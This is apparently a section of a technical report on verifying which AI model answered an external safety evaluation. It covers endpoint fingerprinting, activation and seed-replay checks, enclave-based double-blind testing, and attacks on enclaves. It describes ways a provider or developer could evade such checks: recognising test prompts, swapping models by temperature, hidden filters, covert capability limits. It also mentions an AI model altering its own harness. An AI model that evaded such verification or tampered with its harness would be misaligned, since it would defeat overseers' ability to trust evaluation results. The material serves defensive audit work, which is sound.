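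Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave a single programming task to six combinations of agent and model, 52 times each. Results varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that ranking the agents reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each. Some of the variation may have arisen because the companies hosting the models could change the software or hardware at any time.

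Closed models also differ in how much their scores vary, so evaluators can't safely assume that one model's results are as stable as another's. In three runs of *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of building web applications, the standard deviation of the score was 0.004 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8.

An evaluator can't estimate a success rate precisely from only a few runs. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. A failed rerun also proves little. If an agent can break into a simulated company network in 20% of attempts, a second evaluator who runs it three times will see no successes about half the time.

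However, one genuine success is enough to show that the agent can carry out the attack. A reader can confirm that the attack works by repeating the recorded commands on a fresh copy of the network, which doesn't require the model. This wouldn't show that the model devised the attack.

### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Suppose the 500-request test finds no harmful answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so zero harmful answers in 500 is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests a day could give about 6,000 harmful answers daily.

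To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 answers, none of them harmful. Sending the same 500 requests 60 times wouldn't be enough, because a model that is safe on those requests may still fail on others.

Two honest evaluators can easily disagree about a rare harm. If 0.2% of a model's answers are harmful, a sample of 500 answers will contain no harmful ones about 37% of the time, so one evaluator might report none and another two.

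Grading errors also matter more at such low rates. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200 would flag two or three of 500 answers from a safe model. Such errors are plausible, since two language models that graded the same answers for Larsen agreed only 89% of the time. Human checks should include some of the answers marked harmless, because a grader that misses harmful answers can also produce a score of zero.

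## Finding out which model answered

A rerun can give a different score because a different model answered it, or because the developer changed something else behind the endpoint.

### What lies behind an endpoint

| Part | What it is | How a change could affect the 500-request safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model itself | A more cautious version would give fewer harmful answers |
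| Numerical precision | The number of bits the server uses for each weight and calculation | Fewer bits cost less but change some answers |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, which the developer may hide | One added line about refusing could lower the score |
| Filters | Separate programs that check requests and answers | A filter could block a harmful answer that the model had already written |
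| Routing | Software that decides which model or computer handles a request | A weaker model could answer the most dangerous requests |
| Reasoning budget | How much the model may write for itself before it answers | A small budget could make the model look less capable than it is |

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines a service as honest if, for every request, the probabilities of the possible answers stay within a stated distance of those from the model the customer contracted for, and the bill matches the published price. This definition suits evaluators because the same weights can behave very differently in different services. In 2025, for example, X's users three times got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third, according to *Log Probability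 Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

Some changes are accidents. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's serving software that nobody caught for weeks. It stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in its answers to English questions.

### When people tested one model and used another

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick had come second on Chatbot Arena. Meta had submitted an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that the public couldn't get. The votes for it were genuine, but when the Arena tested the version released for download, it came 32nd.

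Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, small models that label incoming requests. Requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). Anthropic said at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5 (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

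That average is a poor guide to a safety test, because most of the test's requests are of the kinds that the classifiers look for. Suppose 400 of the 500 requests went to Opus 4.8, which refused them all. The 12 harmful answers would then have come from only 100 answers by Fable 5, a rate of 12%. The published 2.4% would be correct for the service but not for Fable 5. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* adds that refusal was another possible setting, so two evaluators who chose different settings could also get different results.

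An evaluator can record disclosed routing, but covert limits are harder to deal with. Goldman reports that Anthropic secretly restricted Claude Fable 5's use for AI research, then dropped the policy the day after launch, when researchers accused it of sabotage (*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Anyone who measured the model's research ability on the first day could have underestimated it, and the transcripts would not have shown why.

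Filters can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A coding test could therefore give different results before and after the change.

Results can also depend on which interface the evaluator uses. Suppose a developer applies some safeguards in its public chatbot but not in its API. An evaluator who tested only the API could report harmful answers that the chatbot's users would never see. Sending the same requests through both interfaces before publishing would reveal the difference.

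### What a version name promises

Developers usually offer two kinds of model name. An alias, such as gpt-4o, can point to a newer version whenever the developer chooses. A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, should always refer to the same version, so evaluators should use one where it exists. Even with a snapshot, the developer may change the filters, hardware or serving software around the model.

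The promise lasts only until the developer retires the model. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and in November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists. This makes it possible in principle to repeat an old test, but outsiders would need Anthropic to run the model.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints from ten companies. Some endpoints return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of the top candidates for the next token. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and asked for one token in return. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, mostly because of the rounding described earlier, so the researchers compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour periods and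 looked for sudden jumps.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes were spread evenly, a two-week evaluation would have about a 3% chance of overlapping with one, while a rerun a year later would more likely than not reach a changed endpoint. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which many companies host, and they found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed the changes. Of the four companies the researchers contacted, two wouldn't discuss the details and two didn't reply.

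This kind of monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware.

### Comparing samples of text

Most evaluators see only text, so they have to compare many answers from the endpoint with many from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Its main experiments used 25 prompts, with about ten answers per prompt from each source.

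The test counts the positions at which pairs of answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint, but an answer from the trusted copy and an answer from the endpoint match at only 14. The test statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. It would be close to zero if both sources had the same distribution of answers. To see whether chance could produce a 12, the checker shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times.

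When the altered models were compressed or carried a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text), the test typically detected the change about three times in four, with a median power of 77.4%. It did better when a different model had answered. The only swaps it missed were between Llama models, and it missed about a quarter of those.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the original about as much as a completely different model would. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, though the researchers say they shared nothing with the company before publication.

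*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results with the same test. It detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often close to 5%, which is no better than its false alarm rate. The test is therefore a reasonable way to catch a swapped model, but passing it is only weak evidence that a model hasn't been mildly compressed.

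### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Much shorter answers can also identify a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for a random number, colour or city, among other things. Language models are bad at picking randomly, and their most frequent answers differ from model to model. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47. The full survey used ten questions in each of four languages and cost $34.44.

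Bruckner checks an endpoint by measuring how far its answer frequencies are from those of a trusted copy, and rejects it if the distance exceeds a threshold. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of honest endpoints and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. Using about 120 one-word answers instead of the full set raised both rates to 10.6%.

An error rate of 7.3% is too high for an accusation. If 5 of 100 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would be expected to catch four or five of them and also reject about seven honest ones. Real checks would probably do worse, because Bruckner estimated the error rates by comparing two halves of the same data. When the trusted copy ran at a different host, the test's AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. (AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.)

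Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before they answer, because the method needs a direct answer. He excluded some leading chat endpoints too, because they used 40 to 60 tokens to produce one visible word, which suggests hidden reasoning. These exclusions leave a serious gap for safety evaluators, who often test reasoning models.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, checked models with only five multiple-choice questions, each asked 50 times. For the four models they studied most closely, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, and each check cost at most five cents. But when they kept the model the same and added an instruction, such as to answer directly or in lowercase, one DeepSeek model passed at most 1% of its checks. A failed check therefore shows that the service has changed, but not that anyone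 swapped the model.

The same data can help estimate how often an endpoint uses a substitute. Suppose the named model picks "blue" 60% of the time, a known substitute picks it 10% of the time, and the endpoint picks it 45% of the time. If the substitute handles a share s of requests, then 0.6(1 − s) + 0.1s = 0.45, so s is 30%. In simulations, Miao and colleagues combined the data from all five questions to estimate both the share and which model was the substitute.

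This calculation assumes that routing doesn't depend on the request. A service like Fable 5's breaks that assumption, since a question about colours would never trigger a hacking filter. The estimated share could therefore be zero even if another model had answered every request in the safety test.

### Closed models and their own past

Outsiders don't have their own trusted copy of a closed model. If they trust the developer, they can compare a cloud company's endpoint with the developer's, which can expose a dishonest or careless host. They can also compare the current answers from the developer's endpoint with its earlier ones.

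Two recent methods make the second comparison cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts for which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probability. At a low temperature, even a tiny change to the model can reverse their order, so a few short answers reveal it. The method needs only the text of the answers and costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best text-only method. The prompts are specific to each endpoint, and the checker may have to find new ones after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint.

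An evaluator could run such a check before, during and after the 500-request test and put the results in the signed record. Someone repeating the test six months later could run the check again. If the endpoint had changed, a rise from 12 harmful answers to 21 would not be evidence against the first evaluator.

These comparisons can detect a change of model but can't establish which model answered. If the developer gave the evaluator an unusually cautious model from the first day, every later check would match the earlier ones. An evaluator can't fix this alone. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it.

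### Fingerprints from inside the model

Much stronger checks are possible if the developer gives the weights to a party both sides trust, such as a government institute. That party can run a recorded answer through the same model and check whether it is consistent with what the model would produce. The checker also needs the full context, including any hidden system prompt, because a different context changes the model's calculation.

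Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to each token. An ordinary hash of these numbers would be useless, since harmless rounding differences would change it completely. The largest activations are the least affected by rounding, so TOPLOC uses only those:

1. While the model writes, the server takes the list of activations from its last layer once every 32 tokens. In a small Llama model, this list has 4,096 numbers.
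2. It picks the 128 largest and notes their positions.
3. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores the coefficients, which take up 258 bytes with one extra number needed for decoding.
4. The checker feeds the prompt and the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model. This is faster than writing the answer again because the model can process all the tokens at once.
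5. The checker finds the 128 largest activations in the copy, calculates the polynomial's value at each of their positions, and compares the two sets of numbers.

Suppose the server uses two points instead of 128, and the largest activations are 3 at position 1 and 5 at position 2. The line y = 2x + 1 passes through both points, so the server stores only the coefficients 2 and 1. A checker running the same model might get 3.01 and 5 at those positions, which is close enough to pass. A different model might have its largest activations, 4 and 6, at positions 7 and 9. The check fails because the line gives 15 and 19 there.

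The real check fails if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much. Runs of the claimed model and prompt on different chips and software never had more than 28 exponent mismatches. Substituting a different model caused at least 125, and adding a short hidden prompt about tacos caused at least 67. Ong and colleagues report no errors in these experiments, but say that slight retraining and 8-bit compression are harder to detect.

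A more serious weakness for safety tests is that TOPLOC doesn't check what wrote the text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a cheap model could write an answer and the named model could then calculate activations for it. A developer could likewise use a filter to write a refusal, then run that refusal through the named model and attach the resulting valid fingerprint.

### Replaying the random choices

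Token-DiFR, the replay method from Karvonen and colleagues described earlier, does check the choice of each token. The evaluator sends a seed with the request, and the checker later uses it to work out which token a trusted copy of the model would have chosen at each position. The checker then averages how far the recorded tokens scored below those choices, capping each shortfall so that one odd token can't dominate the average.

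Suppose an answer begins with "Sorry". At temperature 1, the trusted copy scores "Sorry" at 3.0 and "Sure" at 5.0. The seed adds 1.1 to "Sorry" and 0.4 to "Sure", for totals of 4.1 and 5.4, so the model should have begun with "Sure". "Sorry" scored 1.3 lower, which is about ten times the gap that ordinary rounding might cause. A refusal that came from a filter would probably contain several such tokens, but one alone isn't proof.

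Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens (a few paragraphs). They typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit compression of only the model's short-term memory of the conversation. When a mixture-of-experts model ran on mismatched chips, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

The seed also prevents cheating by adjusting the temperature. Without the seed, a checker can only measure how likely the recorded tokens were on average. In one experiment, researchers adjusted a compressed model's temperature until this average matched the original model's. The check without the seed then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the compression.

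The developer must not choose the seed. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request 20% of the time, a developer could generate ten answers with ten seeds and return a harmless one that would still pass the replay. The evaluator could also try many seeds and report only the worst answers. Deriving the seeds from the log receipt for the registered plan prevents both, provided the record includes every attempt. However, many closed endpoints no longer accept a seed, so developers would have to restore this option for evaluators.

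Karvonen and colleagues also offer a version that compares compressed activations and needs no seed. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens but, like TOPLOC, doesn't show that the model generated the text. They recommend using both versions for important tests.

Replay shows that the answers match the weights the checker holds. If the developer served a cautious version of the model to the evaluator and gave the checker the same weights, every answer would pass. The checker therefore also needs to know which weights ordinary customers get.

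Developers have some interest in solving this problem, because proof of which weights are running would also reveal tampering by their own staff. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes such proof as feasible with current methods and reports that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties each answer to specific weights. Hardware enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs might provide this proof without giving an outsider the weights.

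### Providers that recognise a check

Any check based on special questions can fail if the provider recognises them. Bruckner distinguishes three kinds of dishonest provider. An oblivious provider swaps the model and doesn't look at the traffic, so the one-word test can catch it. A filtering provider recognises known test questions and sends them to the genuine model. An emulating provider tries to copy the genuine model's answer frequencies on any simple question.

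Bruckner proposes countering filtering by rewording the questions each time and mixing them with ordinary traffic. This is sensible, but he hasn't yet tested whether the fingerprint survives rewording. He also argues that emulation is self-defeating, because a provider that can match the genuine model on every everyday question has more or less run that model. That argument is weaker for safety tests, because a model could match another on questions about numbers, colours and cities and still refuse many more requests about poisons.

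A provider can also recognize a check by its settings. Anyone can replay an open-weight model's answers at temperature zero, since the model makes no random choices to recreate. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could serve the genuine model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at every other temperature. Providers can also block a check without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which stopped Chauvin and colleagues' one-token requests there.

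Random, ordinary-looking questions work well against a provider that cheats all its customers, because it can't tell who is checking. They work less well for a safety evaluator, whose 500 requests about poisons and break-ins look like a safety test whichever account sends them. The evaluator can send the same requests from its known account and from an ordinary one, then use Gao and colleagues' test to compare the answers. A difference would suggest that the developer treats the known account specially. But if the developer recognises the requests themselves, both accounts will get the same cautious answers, and the developer may suspend the ordinary account for asking.

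An outsider can avoid some of these problems by choosing which answers to check after the model has produced them. If the developer must log requests, answers and seeds, it can't know in advance which answers the outsider will replay. The FAR.AI summary describes early discussion at the workshop of how to keep such logs securely.

The outsider could replay all 500 test answers and a random sample of ordinary customers' answers against the same weights. If a different model had written 2% of the customers' answers, a sample of 150 would include at least one of that model's answers about 95% of the time. A short answer could still be difficult to recognise as another model's. The developer could also leave answers out of the log, so customers would need receipts to check against it. Someone would also have to protect the privacy of the sampled conversations.

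## Running closed models inside hardware enclaves

A developer that won't hand over its weights can still let outsiders test them inside an enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's operator can't read it. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the core of the operating system has no access to an enclave's memory, debugging tools can't monitor or alter what the enclave runs, and the enclave can produce a signed proof, called a hardware attestation, of the code it loaded.

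For the 500-request test, the developer would send its weights to the enclave and the evaluator would send its requests. Neither would see the other's files. Readers would get a report, signed with a key inside the chip, that ties the 12 harmful answers to one set of weights and one set of requests.

### From boot to shutdown

The signature is credible because the chip's maker burns a unique secret into each chip. As *Double Blind Evals* explains, the chip derives a private key from this secret, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a separate key for encrypting memory.

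Modern enclaves can hold a complete virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Large models also need GPUs, and NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support this kind of protection. An evaluation then has eight steps:

1. **Boot.** One party starts the enclave with the software that both have agreed on.
2. **Measurement.** Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that runs the test. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
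3. **Report.** The enclave creates a new pair of keys. Each party sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the new public key and the nonce.
4. **Check.** Each party verifies the chip's signature and certificate, looks for its own nonce, and compares every measurement with the hash it expected.
5. **Upload.** The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the requests, so that only the holder of the enclave's new private key can read them.
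6. **Run.** The enclave decrypts both, sends the requests to the model and collects the answers. It can also run the grader.
7. **Signed result.** The enclave hashes the weights, the requests, the code and the result, and the chip signs the hashes.
8. **Shutdown.** The chip destroys the memory key, which makes anything left in memory unreadable.

The nonce prevents the host from replaying an old report. Suppose the host ran the agreed software on Monday and a tampered version on Tuesday. It could show Monday's genuine report to the evaluator on Tuesday, but that report wouldn't contain Tuesday's nonce. The public key also has to be inside the report. Otherwise the host could send a genuine report with its own key and read whatever the evaluator uploaded.

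### What a measurement identifies

A measurement alone shows that the enclave is running some fixed software, but not which software. If the developer supplied both the program and its expected hash, a match would show only that the enclave had loaded the developer's file. That file could secretly copy the 500 requests to the developer.

With a reproducible build, the evaluator or anyone it trusts can compute the expected hash from public source code. *Double Blind Evals* points out that only one person needs to rebuild the software and publish a mismatch to expose a substitution.

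Someone must also read the source code. If the enclave's operating system accepts remote logins, an administrator could log in and change the code after the chip has signed the report. The enclave's software therefore needs to disable remote login, the keyboard and the screen, and strictly limit outgoing messages.

The same example undermines the paper's speculation that if a model with advanced hacking abilities tried to alter its own harness or weights, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt immediately. The hash is a measurement of what the enclave loaded, and it doesn't update when memory changes later. An evaluator who wants this protection would have to add software that keeps checking the harness and weights.

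### Results tied to a model and a test

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that connects an enclave to a public transparency log. Their protocol has three stages, each with its own signed statement:

| Stage | What the chip's signature ties together |
|---|---|
| Preparation (optional) | The hash of the full model and the hash of a compressed copy made inside the enclave |
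| Audit | The hashes of the tested model, the test code and the test data, and the result |
| Use | The hash of the model a customer is using, the customer's prompt, the answer and the audit result |

The audit stage removes much of the doubt about a published score. If the log contains a signed statement for the 500-request test, nobody can later attribute the 2.4% to another model or to an easier set of requests. The published pseudocode has a mistake, though. In its audit stage, the chip signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the result, which the enclave publishes separately. Anyone who builds the system should follow the paper's text and include the result in the signed data, because otherwise the host could change it from 12 to 2.

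The preparation stage is for developers whose full model doesn't fit in the enclave. They test a compressed copy, deploy the full model, and rely on the signed link between the two to argue that the result carries over. The signature doesn't support that conclusion, because it proves only that one model was made from the other, not that they behave alike. In the researchers' own multiple-choice test, the compressed model got 51.4% right and the full one 58.9%.

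The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU, with a copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues sent 500 prompts for each of three tests, which covered summaries, multiple-choice questions and toxic answers. A small classifier did the grading in the toxicity test. They ran the same tests on three set-ups without an enclave:

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Toxic answers |
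|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. It cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor, which cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary incorrectly gives 21.7 as the ratio between the enclave and the GPU.

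The enclave's encryption and other overheads explain little of the extra cost, since they slowed the model by only about 10% on the same number of cores. The enclave doubled the price, mainly because it needed a larger machine, and the lack of a GPU accounts for the rest of the increase. The sums are small, though. If the 500 answers averaged 200 tokens each, the enclave run would cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. It would also take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes, which would matter more. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a GPU to cut the overhead to perhaps five times.

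An enclave doesn't remove random variation from test results. The same compressed model's toxicity rate ranged from 1.7% to 2.4% across the three processor set-ups, which the researchers attribute to random sampling. Evaluators still need to register their plan in advance, because the host could pick the best of several runs or cut the enclave's network connection before an unwelcome result reaches the log.

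### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google announced the first evaluation in which an outside tester hid its private test from the developer while the developer hid its closed model from the tester. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, fast model, using unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI) tested the same model using its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined made the software that coordinated the work. According to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

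AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU.

The hardest part of the design was letting each party check the code without exposing the other's secrets. Each party should read everything that will run in the enclave, since a hidden line could send the weights or the prompts elsewhere. But the code that runs a closed model contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading method. *Double Blind Evals* proposes that each party black out its secret parts and that a program then check that those parts call only approved functions.

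Suppose Google wants to hide the order in which its model performs certain calculations. Each calculation might be an addition or a multiplication from a public library such as PyTorch, and none of these functions can open a network connection. The evaluator sees a blacked-out block of code with a signed confirmation that the block uses only approved functions. The evaluator doesn't learn the design, but knows the block can't send the evaluator's prompts to Google.

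In the pilot, this check was incomplete because Gemini relied on Google's own functions as well as public ones, and replacing all of Google's would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code could be neither inspected nor checked against the list.

The paper reports two other gaps. The enclave's operating system is open source and Google publishes its expected hashes, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because Google's private signing keys are among the inputs. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report.

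These gaps matter more than the paper acknowledges. It argues that, in general, a cloud company could cheat only by colluding with the chip's maker, so a customer who thinks collusion unlikely can trust the enclave. In the pilot, however, Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test. It owned the machine, built the operating system, supplied some unread code and verified the report. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can agree on such a procedure and complete it, but it gives someone who distrusts Google much less assurance than the same test on another company's servers would.

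A sceptical reader would also need to trust AVERI. Its staff decrypted the answers and graded them outside the enclave, so an attestation of the run could not cover the grades. The technical report gives no scores for either test.

The pilot followed a much simpler trial in 2024, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe:

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
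|---|---|---|
| Participants | OpenMined, UK AISI, Anthropic | OpenMined, Google, AVERI, MLCommons, Singapore AISI |
| Model | GPT-2, a public model from 2019 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model |
| Test | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unpublished prompts |
| Host | Microsoft's cloud | Google's cloud |
| Model's design | Visible to the evaluator | Partly hidden |
| Who verified the report | Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA | Services run by Google |

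Nothing in the 2024 trial was actually secret, but the developer and the host were separate parties, unlike in the later pilot. Trask and colleagues reported that agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Only 71 seconds of that was spent moving files and computing. *Double Blind Evals* likewise names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

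### Access to a model's internal calculations

Some tests require access to a model's activations as well as its answers. To check whether a model internally represents a request as a test, or whether dangerous knowledge remains after training meant to remove it, an evaluator has to read the activations, or change them and observe the effect. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators need such access to find hidden risks. Developers resist giving this access because it could reveal their designs or weights.

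Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, proposes giving evaluators this access inside an enclave. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) write that the evaluator could record activations, alter them to steer the model, and see which experts handle each token in a mixture-of-experts model. Controls on outgoing data would limit what leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a similar design, with a standard interface that gives evaluators useful signals but no raw weights.

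The limit on outgoing data is essential because an evaluator could use the results to steal the model's weights. If a model has 744 billion weights of one byte each, and the enclave releases at most one gigabyte a day, copying them all would take about two years. A thief might need less data, since activations can reveal something about the weights that produced them. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users of their own system could similarly extract information about a model from its ordinary answers.

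Pour Demain tested whether its approach was fast enough by running GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It used vllm-lens, a free tool from UK AISI that copies out activations while a model runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma, writing for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, report an overhead of 33% to 38% for GLM-5.1. Their detailed figures are 33.4% for that model and 38.3% for a set-up they don't name.

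Most of this overhead comes from how vllm-lens runs the model. The main processor must send the GPU hundreds of instructions to produce one token. Serving software normally records the whole sequence once, then replays it for each token with a single instruction. A replayed recording would skip the step that copies out the activations, so vllm-lens turns recording off. In an enclave, the processor and GPU must encrypt everything they send each other, and hundreds of small exchanges take much longer than one.

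| Unnamed set-up | Without an enclave | In an enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal serving, with recordings | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Recordings off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Recordings off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

An evaluator would notice a larger slowdown than the headline percentages suggest. On these figures, inspecting activations takes 3.5 times as long as normal serving without an enclave, and 4.9 times as long with one. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning recordings off only for the layers under inspection, but nobody had yet built this into vllm-lens. Even at about five times the normal duration, a test of a few hundred requests is still practical.

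### How much slower ordinary tests run

*Double Blind Evals* gives an overhead of less than 5% for its method, a figure taken from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measured in the pilot. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the usual overhead at 5% to 7%, and GLM-5.1 lost 6.7% in normal serving.

Newer chips may slow down more inside enclaves. Before running its own tests in June, Tinfoil (2026) found almost no public measurements beyond single GPUs of the H100's generation. NVIDIA reports minimal overhead on its newer Blackwell chips, based on tests with one family of models. Phala, which also sells enclave services, measured losses of 13% to 22% on the B300, a Blackwell chip, and up to 25% for mixture-of-experts models. It explains that GPUs have become much faster but the encrypted path to them hasn't, so the path takes up a growing share of the time. The same software lost about 10% on a slower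 GPU and about 26% on the B300.

Even a 25% loss of speed would only turn a three-hour test into a four-hour one, so speed is no longer a good reason to refuse an enclave evaluation. Model size is a better reason, because the largest models need many machines. The pilot's model fitted on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and GLM-5.1 needed eight GPUs. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could leak details of a model's design. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those already in place.

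### Whom the evaluator has to trust

An enclave replaces trust in the developer with trust in several other parties, starting with the chip's maker. Every signature depends on the maker's secrets. If those secrets leak, or the maker mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips, a forged report looks the same as a real one.

The maker also writes the lowest layers of software, which are closed, so nobody outside can rebuild them. *Double Blind Evals* argues that this risk is limited, because every customer gets the same firmware and the operator can't change it to target one of them. The firmware can still have flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD began releasing fixes in December 2025. The signed report includes the firmware version, so evaluators can and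 should reject chips without the fix.

Mistakes in the software above the firmware are probably more common. In April 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published its audit of an enclave service that WhatsApp built to run AI on private messages. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one severe case, described in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system loaded some settings after taking its measurement. An insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used a setting to load malicious code, and the signed report would have looked normal. In a safety evaluation, the same mistake could let a developer add a filter that refuses harmful requests.

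Several physical attacks in 2025 made the host a bigger concern. In the best known, TEE.fail, researchers placed a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard. The attack also requires control of the operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as cheap and simple, and concludes that after a three-minute attack the enclaves of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA can no longer be trusted. The researchers told SecurityWeek that NVIDIA's enclaves are affected because its GPUs rely on an Intel or AMD enclave for attestation.

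AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its products were never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel also considers such attacks out of scope, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail side-channel attack* (2025), which reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory. After an earlier attack that year, Intel advised customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to an extra encryption feature in some of its processors.

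That reply is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers. It does not help an evaluator whose enclave is in the developer's own data centre, because the developer being tested has physical access to the hardware. A developer with enough skill and motive could extract the keys, read the private requests and sign a false report without the chip maker's help.

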